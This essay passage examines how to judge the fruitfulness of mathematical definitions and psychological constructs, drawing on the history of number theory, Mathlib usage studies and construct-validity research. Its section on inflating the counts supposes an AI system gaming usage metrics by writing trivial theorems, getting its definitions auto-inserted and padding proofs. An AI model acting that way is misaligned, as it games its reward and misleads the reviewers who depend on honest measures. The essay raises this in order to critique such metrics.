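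One could reduce these problems by asking the same people or program to shorten the body twice with equal effort, once with the new definition and once without it. This would measure how much the definition helps them, though a more skilled group might get a different answer.

### The Legendre symbol

A definition can be important even if its compression gain is low at first, and a high gain may reflect only convenient notation. Tappenden's main example shows how hard it can be to tell an important definition from a convenient notation.

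For two different odd primes *p* and *q*, one can ask whether *p* has the same remainder as some square number when both are divided by *q*, and the same question with *p* and *q* exchanged. The law of quadratic reciprocity states that the two answers agree unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they differ. For 5 and 11, both answers are yes. For 3 and 7, which both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, the answers differ because 7 has the same remainder as 1² when divided by 3, but no square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7.

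The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced a symbol in 1798 that removes the exception from the statement. For an odd prime *p*, the symbol (*n*/*p*) has three possible values:

- 0 if *p* divides *n*;
- 1 if *p* does not divide *n* and some square has the same remainder as *n* on division by *p*;
- −1 if no square does.

The law then becomes (*p*/*q*)(*q*/*p*) = (−1)^((*p*−1)(*q*−1)/4).

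The Legendre symbol helped simplify a proof of quadratic reciprocity as well as its statement. The simpler statement alone looks like cheating, since the cases have only moved from the theorem into the definition. Tappenden points out that one could "unify" milkshakes and Saturn in the same way, by defining a word that means "milkshake or Saturn". But Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof of the law had eight cases, and in the 1850s Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalization of the symbol to reduce them to two. A measure of compression gain could have detected this improvement about fifty years after Legendre introduced the symbol, or earlier if somebody had thought to rewrite the proof.

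Tappenden argues that whether the Legendre symbol is natural or just a clever abbreviation is itself a mathematical question, and that mathematicians have answered it. Some of the evidence that it is natural was easy to check early. The symbol is multiplicative, so (*mn*/*p*) = (*m*/*p*)(*n*/*p*), and its values repeat as *n* increases by *p*. Tappenden calls such properties "experience-tested indicators that a function is well-behaved". They would be a poor test on their own, because the function that gives every number the value 1 also has both.

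The strongest evidence took much longer to appear. Gauss and others looked for similar laws about cubes, fourth powers and higher powers, which required new kinds of number and eventually a different way of posing the question. In 1927 Emil Artin proved a general law that includes these as special cases. It uses a function now called the Artin symbol, which reduces to the Legendre symbol in the case of squares. Artin's proof came about 130 years after Legendre's definition and nearly 200 years after Leonhard Euler began the work on reciprocity.

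Counting generalizations would not have revealed this any sooner. As Tappenden notes, one can always generalize a theorem, but most generalizations are uninteresting. Artin's law matters because the work behind it connects and explains results from many parts of mathematics, including the division of the circle, complex analysis and elliptic functions.

Successful predictions might be an earlier sign that a definition is fruitful. Euler conjectured the reciprocity law by looking for patterns in particular primes, decades before Gauss proved it, and Tappenden takes such success as evidence that the properties involved are natural. One could count how many new cases fit such a pattern. But Euler found the pattern without Legendre's symbol, so the count would support the underlying distinction between squares and non-squares rather than the notation.

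### Redefining primes and integers

In another of Tappenden's cases, mathematicians changed the definition of a familiar word. The school definition is that a number other than 1 is prime if it is divisible only by 1 and itself. An alternative is that *a* is prime if, whenever *a* divides a product *bc*, it divides *b* or *c*. The two definitions are equivalent for whole numbers greater than 1, as Euclid in effect knew.

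The two definitions can differ in larger number systems. One such system consists of the numbers *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are integers. Here 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 has no proper factors in this system, so it still meets the school definition. But it divides the second product without dividing either factor, so it fails the alternative. Algebraic number theorists reserve the word "prime" for numbers that meet the alternative and call those that meet the school definition "irreducible", because the most important facts about primes depend on the alternative.

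For about two thousand years, counting theorems could not have distinguished between these definitions, because every theorem about the primes among the ordinary whole numbers holds under both. Mathematicians had a reason to prefer one only after they began to study larger systems in the nineteenth century.

Early evidence would have supported the wrong definition of "integer". When mathematicians add a new number such as √5 to the fractions, they have to decide which of the resulting numbers count as integers. The obvious choice is the numbers *a* + *b*√5 with whole *a* and *b*. Gauss and Ernst Kummer made the corresponding choice in the systems they studied, and it worked there. Tappenden explains that it does not work in general, and that in 1871, some forty years after Gauss's work, Richard Dedekind found the definition still used today.

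When √5 is included, the obvious definition of an integer gives the number 4 two essentially different factorizations, 2 × 2 and (√5 − 1)(√5 + 1). Dedekind's definition also counts (√5 − 1)/2 and (√5 + 1)/2 as integers. Their product is 1, so the two factorizations now differ only trivially, as 2 × 3 differs from (−2) × (−3). A compression score based on the systems Gauss and Kummer had studied would have ranked the obvious definition higher, because it is shorter and gave the same results in those systems.

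### Reasons available at the start

Some definitions come with better early evidence. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described *proof-generated* definitions, which mathematicians adopt because they need them to prove a particular conjecture. Werndl (2009) points out in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* that Lakatos cannot have meant only that proofs use the definition, since every definition eventually appears in proofs. The conjecture has to be one that people already value.

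One of Lakatos's examples is uniform convergence. Mathematicians wanted to prove that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous. This is false if "converges" means only that the values settle down at each point. Between 0 and 1, the functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on are all continuous, but their limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it is 1. The theorem holds if the functions must approach the limit everywhere at the same time, which is what uniform convergence requires. A definition like this is useful as soon as it is introduced, and one can measure its usefulness then by counting the existing conjectures it helps to prove.

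But this count would miss many good definitions. Werndl studied about ten definitions of randomness from ergodic theory, the mathematical study of how systems behave in the long run, and found that only one, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, was proof-generated. It measures the greatest average amount of information a system can produce per step.

Andrey Kolmogorov introduced the entropy of a dynamical system in 1958, and Yakov Sinai gave the now standard definition in 1959. Mathematicians wanted to know when two systems are *isomorphic*, meaning essentially the same apart from the labels on their states. They could compare the systems' spectra, but they suspected that two systems with the same spectrum might not be isomorphic. Isomorphic systems must also have the same entropy. An endless series of fair coin tosses has an entropy of 1 bit per step and a series of rolls of a fair four-sided die has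 2 bits, so the two are not isomorphic, even though they have the same spectrum. Kolmogorov proved this in his first paper on the subject, which confirmed the suspicion.

In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that any two such series of independent trials are isomorphic if their entropies are equal. For example, a five-sided die that lands on one side half the time and on each of the others an eighth of the time also produces 2 bits per roll, so its series of rolls is isomorphic to that of the fair four-sided die. Someone counting theorems early on would have known that entropy had solved one known problem, but not that twelve years later it would completely classify these systems.

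Werndl found that mathematicians often justify a definition by showing that it is equivalent to a condition they already care about. An example is *weak mixing*, which dates from 1932. Imagine stirring cream into coffee. If cream makes up a tenth of the cup, then once the two have mixed well it should also make up about a tenth of any part of the cup. A system is strongly mixing if it approaches this state and stays close to it. It is weakly mixing if it does so except at moments that become vanishingly rare. Formally, for any regions *A* and *B*, the average of

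|*μ*(*TⁱA* ∩ *B*) − *μ*(*A*)*μ*(*B*)|

over the first *n* steps must tend to zero as *n* grows, where *μ* is the share of the whole that a region fills, and *TⁱA* is where the contents of *A* are after *i* steps.

There were good reasons for the exception for rare moments, though it looks arbitrary. Eberhard Hopf arrived at weak mixing by asking what property a system needs if two copies of it, treated as one combined system, are to be *ergodic*, which roughly means that the combined system does not split into separate parts that never mix. Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann arrived at an equivalent definition in the same year by asking which systems have a continuous spectrum. The definition became more important some thirty years later, with the rise of chaos research in the 1960s, because it also expresses the idea that events in the distant past give almost no information about the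 present.

This suggests that one could also count, early on, how many independently valued conditions a new definition turns out to match. The count should include only conditions that others had already specified, because "evenish" also has endlessly many equivalents, such as "even or equal to 5 × 7". We can't tell from these studies how reliable the count would be. Werndl and Tappenden examine definitions that lasted, and we would also need to know how many definitions matched a respected condition and then led nowhere.

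Compression gain is better at detecting a more modest improvement, which Werndl calls redundancy-justification. Some textbooks define a σ-algebra, a collection of sets used in measuring size and probability, by four conditions, although the fourth follows from the other three. Deleting the fourth gives a shorter definition of the same thing, and the benefit is immediate. But Werndl notes that the original version of a definition may be easier to understand, and so more suitable for an introductory textbook.

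Asking people to judge the reasons given for a definition may not show whether the definition is good, because those reasons can be wrong even when it is. In 1970 Ornstein gave a new definition of a *Bernoulli system*, a system equivalent to a series of independent trials. It requires a way of dividing the system's states into cells so that the cells the system occupies at different times are independent and the full record of cells identifies its state. Ornstein needed both conditions to make the new definition equivalent to the old one. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Lawrence Sklar instead presented the definition as capturing an intuitive idea of randomness. Werndl objects that their interpretation also fits systems that are not Bernoulli systems, including one that is not even ergodic. Textbooks may not correct such a mistake because, according to Werndl, they often give no justification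 for their definitions.

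## What libraries of machine-checked mathematics show

Philosophers mostly study definitions that lasted, but a formal library also contains definitions that led to little. Mathlib, the largest library for Lean, is a single collection of definitions and theorems that a community writes and maintains. It has tens of thousands of definitions, many of which are rarely used.

A library also provides records that a historian lacks. When Lean checks a proof, it builds a complete version that includes the name of every earlier definition and theorem the proof uses. A program can read those names and link each item to the items it uses. The contributors also keep every past version of Mathlib, so one can find out what it contained on a given day and how often a definition was used at that time.

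The dates need care because they record when someone formalized an idea, which may be centuries after someone first had it. Mathlib mostly covers undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, so a contributor who adds the definition of a compact space already knows what mathematicians have done with compact spaces.

### What contributors single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used Mathlib to find out whether a program can tell which theorems mathematicians value before anybody has used them. The study does not survey mathematicians. It relies on three traces that they leave in the library, which contains 237,115 theorems once one leaves out most of those that Lean generates automatically:

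- *Marked* theorems. Each file begins with documentation, where contributors often list the file's main results. They have marked 3,205 theorems in this way.
- *Listed* theorems. These appear on one of four lists that accompany Mathlib, including a well-known list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- *Named* theorems. The documentation of 1,684 theorems calls them by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

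The three groups hardly overlap, so a pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from one group's habits.

Gangloff then measured two kinds of features for each theorem. The ex-ante features, which are available as soon as someone has proved the theorem, include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, how improbable the wording is under a language model, how closely the theorem resembles earlier ones, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. The usage features, which depend on what happens later, include the number of items that use the theorem, a version of compression gain, and PageRank, which gives more credit for use by items that are themselves heavily used.

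Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, weights each feature so that the weighted total best separates the singled-out theorems from the rest. Gangloff fitted the weights on some files and tested them on others, because theorems from the same file tend to resemble each other.

The evaluation uses AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen theorem that contributors singled out above a randomly chosen one from the same subfield that they did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

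For comparison, Gangloff used a *language-model judge*, a language model asked to rate or compare outputs. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (2024), rated each theorem from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. It did not see the theorems' names, which could have revealed which ones were famous.

### Theorems and definitions come apart

Contributors also list the main definitions of each file. They have marked 2,735 of the 43,306 definitions that people wrote, or about one in sixteen. Gangloff computed the same features for these, with two substitutions. A definition's type, which specifies what kind of thing it defines (a property of natural numbers, for example), took the place of the statement, and the expression that defines it took the place of the proof. The AUROCs were as follows:

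| Score | Marked theorems | Listed theorems | Named theorems | Marked definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.609 |
| Usage features | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Both together | 0.783 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 | 0.549 |

Which theorems contributors choose as main results is fairly predictable on the day the theorems are proved. The weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on a long chain of earlier results from several subfields. Knowing how often a theorem is later used adds almost nothing to the prediction. A file's main theorem is often the end of its argument, so later proofs may rarely need it. Contributors constantly use small lemmas about sums and inequalities that nobody would call main results.

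When Gangloff showed the judge model each theorem's statement and proof, it tied with the features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on the lists. It did nearly as well from the statement alone. Gangloff attributes its lead on the lists to what it had learned about which theorems people teach and survey.

The features can also predict which theorems curators will later add to the lists. Gangloff fitted weights to the four lists as they stood on four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, then ranked the theorems that were in Mathlib but not yet on a list. Those that curators later added had a median rank around the 87th to 89th percentile.

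The weights also work in at least one other library, Metamath, which has a different logic and different contributors. On Metamath's own list of 100 famous theorems, weights fitted on Mathlib scored 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights fitted on Metamath itself. Ordinary papers are harder because their authors leave most dependencies implicit. In a sample of 20,144 papers, features of the statement scored 0.529 at predicting which results the authors had put in the introduction, barely better than guessing, while the judge scored 0.669.

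For definitions, unlike theorems, usage predicts the marks better than the ex-ante features do, and adding those features to usage raises the AUROC by only 0.005. The judge performs close to chance. When Gangloff applied a model fitted on theorems to definitions without changing it, its AUROC was only 0.522, so a score that works well for theorems is almost useless for definitions.

Gangloff also took the 7,577 definitions in Mathlib on 1 July 2024, counted how often each name appeared in the library then and in a 2026 version, and tested how well a model could predict which would be in the most-used tenth in the later version. Adding the ex-ante features to a model that already included each definition's use in July 2024 changed the AUROC by −0.002. When the task was to predict which definitions would gain the most uses, the features added at most 0.013, which was within the margin of error.

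Gangloff concludes that "only the value of definitions needs hindsight", and suggests that a system exploring mathematics should admit new definitions on trial, then keep or drop them based on how much they help with later theorems.

### How far to trust the result on definitions

This conclusion fits Carnap's story about temperature, in which nobody could have told from the definition alone whether laws would follow. But the conclusion is worded more strongly than the evidence supports.

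The dated test leaves out the case that matters most, a new definition with no users yet. Gangloff tested what a definition's form adds to a prediction once its current use is known, which doesn't show how well form predicts later use by itself. If short, general definitions attract users early, form would predict later use but add nothing to a model that already included early use. A better test would take all the definitions added in a given month, before anything used them, and predict from their form which would have the most users two years later. Mathlib's history contains the data for this.

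The evidence may also be circular. Contributors may mark a definition as main because people use it, or people may use it because the documentation points them to it. Gangloff recovered the dates when theorems joined the lists, but the marks on definitions come from a single version of the library. One could keep only the marks contributors made when they first added a file. If usage still predicted those marks, they could not simply be a response to usage.

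Some of the "later" use may date from the day the definition was added. A contributor who defines a new kind of space will often prove twenty or thirty basic facts about it in the same file, and each of them adds to the count of users. A file's main definition would then have more users than its auxiliary definitions as soon as it entered the library. Counting only users in other files, preferably written by other people, would come closer to measuring uptake.

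We can infer little about current models from the judge's poor result. Gangloff mentions that in 2026 Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely autonomously, and a model that capable might be a much better judge than a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024. Its training data would also include more about which definitions became standard, so some of its success might be due to hindsight too.

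Gangloff chose the features by hand, mainly with theorems in mind. The length of a proof relative to its statement is a meaningful measure for a theorem, but it isn't clear what the length of a defining expression relative to its type would measure. No feature records the early evidence that mattered in Werndl's cases, such as an existing conjecture that the definition helps to prove or a respected condition that it matches. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes FERMAT, a system that uses a language model to evolve scoring programs instead of relying on hand-written ones. A similar search might find better features for definitions.

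Gangloff has shown that some simple measurements of form are poor at finding important definitions, but not that every early measurement would be. Usage, which is known only in hindsight, isn't a great guide either. Its AUROC of 0.677 means that it ranks an unmarked definition above a marked one in about a third of comparisons.

The proposal to keep definitions provisionally is sensible anyway, and another of Gangloff's experiments supports it. Anyone who proposes a definition has to choose among close variants, and the features distinguish such variants poorly even for theorems. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants of known theorems, producing 1,467 groups that each contained one real theorem. The features' apparent success at first came mainly from the text before each theorem in its file, which leads up to the theorem.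 Without that information, the features identified the real theorem in 33% of groups, against 21% for guessing. Gangloff also removed the counts of arguments, which can reveal how the model built a variant, and left special cases out of the training data. The resulting weights ranked a special case above the real theorem in 84% of pairs.

### What a usage count measures

If usage is the best available guide to whether a definition is fruitful, it matters what the usage count includes. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped the library as it stood on 2 February 2026 and found 308,129 items with 8.4 million links between them. The most used item, which 89,936 other items use, is part of the machinery Lean uses to read numerals. The second, with 69,580, is the fact that everything equals itself, and the Chinese remainder theorem is not in the top hundred.

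These rankings look strange because Lean itself inserted 74.2% of the links to fill in details that contributors left implicit. When someone writes *a* + 0 = *a*, for example, Lean adds references to its general notion of addition, to its treatment of numerals, and to the facts that make both available for the kind of number in question.

Mathlib also contains automatically generated copies of theorems. A textbook author can prove something about multiplication and write "similarly for addition", but Lean needs a separate theorem for addition, so contributors use a tool to generate it. Li and colleagues find that in the parts of Mathlib that consist largely of such copies, 80% to 92% of the theorems are unused. The copies still count as users of every definition they mention, so a definition can gain a second set of users without anyone thinking about it again.

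Li and colleagues conclude that such counts measure technical utility rather than mathematical depth. This is mostly compatible with Gangloff's result on definitions, despite the apparent conflict, because Gangloff left out the directories that contain Lean's machinery and compared definitions only within a subfield. Gangloff therefore never compared the treatment of numerals with the definition of a topological space.

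The network study supports Gangloff in one respect. Items that Lean classes as definitions are used by a median of 4 other items and a mean of 58. For theorems the median is 1 and the mean is 5.5, and 44.8% are not used by any other item. Definitions seem to exist for other items to use, while many theorems are endpoints. In a ranking of types alone, where Lean puts many basic concepts, the top three are categories, the real numbers and topological spaces, which most mathematicians would accept as important.

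Gangloff's usage features still include the links that Lean inserts, however. Counting only the links that contributors typed might predict the marks better. The dated test came closer to this by counting names in the text, but that method misses definitions that people write as symbols, such as ∑ for a sum.

An item's rank also depends on the formula used. Li and colleagues ranked the items by number of users, by PageRank, and by how often an item lies on the shortest path between two others. No item is in the top ten of all three rankings. PageRank ranks the basic constructor for categories first because a region of 59,724 items depends on it. The shortest-path measure ranks the construction of the real numbers highly because it connects algebra to analysis.

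Counts of how often a definition is used can easily miss uses outside its own library. *TheoremGraph* (2026) maps 25 Lean libraries and counts the links inside each one. Mathlib accounts for 97.4% of those links. Most dependencies of the other libraries point into Mathlib, so such counts leave them out. If the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a Mathlib definition every day, those uses would not be counted.

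### Depth, compression and the length of proofs

Two other measures from 2026 are meant to avoid counting users. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics that people value differs from the mass of all valid deductions because it can be compressed with nested definitions and theorems. The standard example, also discussed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), is the way we write numbers. With only zero and "the next number after", writing one thousand takes a thousand steps, but decimal notation takes four digits.

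Aksenov and colleagues tested the idea on Mathlib by comparing each item's written length with its length after every reference is replaced by what it stands for, down to primitive symbols. The expanded length grows exponentially with the number of layers of definitions below an item, while the written length stays about the same.

Gangloff's data fit this picture for theorems. A theorem's expanded size and the height of the chain below it rank theorems in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.96), and each predicts the contributors' choices with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.73. That is good for a single feature, but all the features together predict the choices much better.

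Depth is less useful for judging a new definition, because it measures how much earlier definitions shorten the new one, and we want to know how much the new one will shorten later work. In algebraic geometry, for example, a scheme is a kind of space whose definition rests on many others. One could call a scheme "lucky" if it is empty or has exactly 35 points. This definition is as useless as "evenish", but it looks highly compressed because it is short to write and very long when expanded. All of that compression comes from the definition of a scheme. By Gangloff's account, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* proposes that an agent should justify the results it selects, for instance by how much they shorten the proofs of other results. This criterion does consider later work, but measuring it requires later proofs, so we again have to wait for them.

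In *Learning to discover interesting mathematics*, Patel, Rammal and colleagues (2026) divide the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, reasoning that a short statement with a long proof makes the result of a lot of work easy to reuse. According to Gangloff, they checked this ratio against how much a theorem helps to compress the library. In Gangloff's own tests, the ratio alone reached 0.685 on marked theorems, 0.666 on listed ones and 0.693 on named ones. Gangloff also found that famous theorems in Metamath and in a third library, HOL Light, tended to have long proofs for short statements.

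The ratio is therefore informative, but it has clear exceptions. Some routine calculations are long even though their results are short to state, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. Definitions have no proofs, so the ratio can measure them only indirectly, through the theorems that use them.

The length of a proof also depends on who wrote it and with what tools. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) compares Lean proofs by OpenAI's systems with those in Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs are longer, state more intermediate claims and leave more hypotheses unused. Correcting for automated tools removes most of the extra length. One such tool, omega, settles arithmetic questions and writes a certificate of its answer into the proof. A contributor who types that one word can therefore add a lot to the proof that Lean stores, which is the version Gangloff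 measured.

*Par for the Proof* (2026) instead shortens proofs. It notes that agents increasingly write proofs with correctness as the only goal, and that these proofs are often long. A language model proposes shorter versions, a second program makes fine-grained rewrites, and Lean measures each candidate. Halving a proof this way would halve the theorem's ratio without changing how interesting the theorem is.

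### Inflating the counts

Mathlib's contributors have little reason to inflate usage counts, since they aren't paid according to how often their definitions are used. But training a system to produce definitions with high usage counts would reward it for inflating those counts, and there are several easy ways to do that.

The crudest way to inflate the measure is to prove trivial theorems about the definition, like those listed for evenish numbers. Replacing the count with PageRank does not stop this. In Gangloff's version, an item that nothing else uses still has a small basic score, and it divides most of that score equally among the items it uses. A typical Mathlib theorem uses 21 other items, but a trivial one might use only 3. If nothing uses either theorem, the trivial one passes seven times as much to the definition.

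Another method is to have Lean insert the definition automatically. One Lean rule lets it treat any semiring (a system with addition and multiplication, like the whole numbers) as a simpler structure in which multiplication need not be associative. Li and colleagues count 56,019 theorems and definitions that use this rule. A system that managed to put a pointless definition in a similar position could gain thousands of uses at once in theorems whose authors had never heard of it.

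A system could also pad its proofs. This raises both the ratio of proof length to statement length and Gangloff's version of compression gain, which credits a theorem with the length of its proof for each use after the first.

Mathlib's main protection is that human maintainers must approve every change. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* allows AI but asks contributors to disclose which tools they used and how, to understand everything the AI wrote, and to vouch for all the code they submit. In March 2026 it said that AI-written code still fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". Those standards cover correctness, generality, fit with the rest of the library and ease of maintenance. Models have improved since March, but a trivial theorem about evenish numbers would fail on generality however well a model wrote it.

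In a discussion on the Lean Zulip (2025), the community's forum, contributors disagreed about whether disclosing AI use would help. One participant called labels for AI use irrelevant, and Michael Rothgang replied that reviewers look for different things when AI has contributed.

Reviewers' time is limited. Mathlib had just under 2,000 open proposed changes in September 2025, and *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a post by the blogger thequantummilkman, describes a growing backlog that AI coding tools add to. The post discusses "merely true", Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's proposal for a separate library that could accept AI-generated work. *Lean Pool* (2026) already describes an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics.

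Keeping AI-generated mathematics in separate libraries would protect Mathlib's usage counts, but the counts in those libraries would mostly record machines using definitions that other machines wrote. *Lean Census* (2026) compares AI-generated Lean libraries with Mathlib on reuse, compression and other statistics, using a scale on which 1 is the distance of a typical area of Mathlib from the rest. The scale gives the size of a difference but not its direction, so a high figure for reuse shows that a library is unusual but not whether its definitions are better or worse. Li and colleagues offer their own figures as a baseline for detecting changes in Mathlib as AI writes more of it.

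Gangloff's proposal has the same problem. If a system keeps a definition provisionally and then writes the theorems that use it, the system produces the evidence for its own definition. As suggested for compression gain, it would help to fix the target theorems in advance and have the system try to prove them with and without the definition, given the same computing time.

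## Use in experiments as evidence that a concept is fruitful

An experimenter has less control over the evidence than someone who writes both a definition and the theorems that use it. Anyone can prove more theorems about evenish numbers, but no definition can guarantee that people who score high on a new questionnaire will differ in any other way from people who score low. Unlike a count of theorems, a difference that other laboratories also find shows that the concept picks out something measurable that has stable relations with other things.

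Besides having stable relations to other variables, a fruitful concept has to predict something that existing measures don't, or make the existing laws simpler. Suppose someone adds a person's shoe size to their score on an anxiety questionnaire and calls the total "grum". Grum will probably correlate with both height and panic attacks in every laboratory that measures it. But shoe size and the anxiety score, used separately, predict height and panic attacks at least as well.

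### Constructs and their networks

A *construct* is a concept, such as anxiety, that researchers in an empirical science measure indirectly. They can't check an anxiety questionnaire against a person's true level of anxiety, because nobody can observe that level directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to judge such a test without a fully trustworthy standard. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that the evidence supports interpreting its scores as measurements of the construct.

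The evidence comes from what Cronbach and Meehl call a *nomological network*, the system of laws in which the construct occurs. These laws may relate constructs to one another, but at least some must involve something observable. Cronbach and Meehl cite Carnap among their philosophical sources, and their rule for adding a construct resembles his requirement of fruitfulness. Scientists may add a construct if it leads to new laws that observation confirms, or if it lets them predict the same observations from fewer laws, which is the empirical counterpart of compression gain.

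They illustrate the method with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety is now the better interpretation, because ambition should be related to career aims. Someone who counted only the positive correlations would miss this evidence against ambition.

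Varied predictions are better evidence that a concept is fruitful than similar ones. One scale in a well-known personality questionnaire was originally based on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters in Minnesota who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. Professional actors also had raised scores, and supervisors tended to describe high-scoring nurses as unafraid of mental patients. The construct connects these results, which would otherwise look unrelated. Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician familiar with the scale could have guessed them, yet it is very hard to write a short description of behaviour that covers them all.

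They doubted that one number could usually express construct validity, but thought researchers could sometimes set upper and lower limits on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is irrelevant to creativity as defined. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a practical problem that requires creativity, one can tentatively say that at least 36% is relevant. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range for ranking two definitions.

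A failed prediction may mean that the test is bad, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was badly designed. A researcher may revise the test or the theory, but must then check the new version on what Cronbach and Meehl call "a fresh body of data". Otherwise the revision may fit only chance features of the first sample.

### Anxiety sensitivity

*Anxiety sensitivity* is the belief that the bodily symptoms of anxiety are harmful. Someone with high anxiety sensitivity may think a racing heart is a heart attack, while someone with low sensitivity finds it merely unpleasant. Psychologists already had the concept of trait anxiety, a general tendency to react anxiously, and critics suspected that the new concept was much the same.

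*Anxiety Sensitivity and Psychological Vulnerability* (Lerew, 1999) reprints a 1997 study by Norman Schmidt, Lerew and Robert Jackson that tested this on new cadets at the United States Air Force Academy. The cadets filled in questionnaires on both constructs at the start of five weeks of basic training, which the academy deliberately makes stressful. For example, cadets have no schedules or clocks and can't predict whether the next activity will be an exam or a five-mile run. Of 1,401 participants, 1,172 remained after exclusions.

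About 6% of these cadets reported at least one unexpected panic attack during training, compared with about 20% of the tenth with the highest anxiety sensitivity. Trait anxiety did not predict the attacks, but anxiety sensitivity did, even after the researchers controlled for trait anxiety and, in a separate analysis, for a history of panic attacks. The new definition therefore identified a risk that the existing measure missed.

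The effect was small, since four in five of the highest scorers had no attack. The comparison with trait anxiety was also a weaker test than it looks, because the trait anxiety scale may not have worked properly in this group. At the start of training, it correlated only 0.09 with the cadets' current anxiety symptoms, much less than a scale of general anxiety should.

The cadets also reported their own panic attacks on a short form. In earlier non-clinical samples, interviews did not confirm panic attacks in 45% of the people who had reported at least one on this form. People who fear their symptoms may be more likely to call an episode a panic attack. The academy recorded which cadets left during training, and anxiety sensitivity did not significantly predict who left, although only 29 did.

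Laboratory experiments provide more independent support. Among people who had never had a spontaneous panic attack, those with high anxiety sensitivity reacted more fearfully to hyperventilation, caffeine and inhaled carbon dioxide. Researchers have therefore used the construct to make several kinds of successful prediction. Even so, *Anxiety sensitivity, its stability and longitudinal association with severity of anxiety symptoms* (2019) describes continuing disagreement over whether it is distinct from trait anxiety. The questionnaire dates from 1987, so the cadet study came ten years later, and the dispute was still unresolved after more than thirty years.

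### Thousands of new measures a year

Few constructs receive this much testing. In *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) examined the use of measures with the American Psychological Association's PsycInfo database, which records the tests used in each study. Most measures had been used only once or twice, but seven, including the Beck Depression Inventory, each had more than 10,000 recorded uses. Nearly all of the widely used tests were clinical.

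Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *A Fragmented Field*, combined two of the association's databases covering about 30 years and found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year, and that the field has become more fragmented.

Their online supplement, *A fragmented field*, measures fragmentation by Hill–Shannon diversity,

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is measure *i*'s share of all recorded uses. If researchers use four measures equally often, *D* is 4. If one of the four has 97% of the uses and the others have 1% each, *D* is only about 1.2. For psychology as a whole, *D* is 1,626. It is 132 in cognitive psychology, 499 in health and clinical psychology, and 919 in personality and social psychology. A field that studies many different things will also have a high *D*, so the figure alone doesn't tell us how many of the measures are redundant.

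One or two studies are too few to show whether a construct enters into any laws, so we can't conclude that most of these constructs have failed. Carnap's psychologists, by contrast, abandoned their concepts after looking for laws and finding none. Elson and colleagues attribute the proliferation partly to researchers promoting their own brands and partly to the difficulty of finding existing measures in a huge literature. A low usage count may therefore mean only that nobody else has looked for laws involving the construct.

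Elson and colleagues regard proliferation as a serious barrier to cumulative science. Iliescu, Greiff and Ziegler reply that it is a natural part of research, that it often has benign causes, and that restricting it might slow progress. They have a point about new constructs, since anxiety sensitivity would have looked redundant to many people in 1987. But even if every new measure were created for a good reason, researchers would still need to find out which ones duplicate others.

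### One name for two things, and two names for one

Psychologists use the term *jingle fallacy* for the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they have the same name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025) describes two measures of "orderliness", one with the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would score differently on the two. In the association's test database, Elson and colleagues found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale".

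The opposite mistake, the *jangle fallacy*, is to assume that two measures capture different things because their names differ. "Grit" is often suspected of being an example, since it may be largely conscientiousness under another name.

Both fallacies inflate counts of use. If 15 tests share a name and 20 studies use each test, a search for the name will find 300 studies that seem to be about one successful concept, though the tests may measure 15 different things. And if someone renames conscientiousness and repeats 20 known findings about it, a count will show a new construct with 20 true and replicable findings, all of which psychologists already knew.

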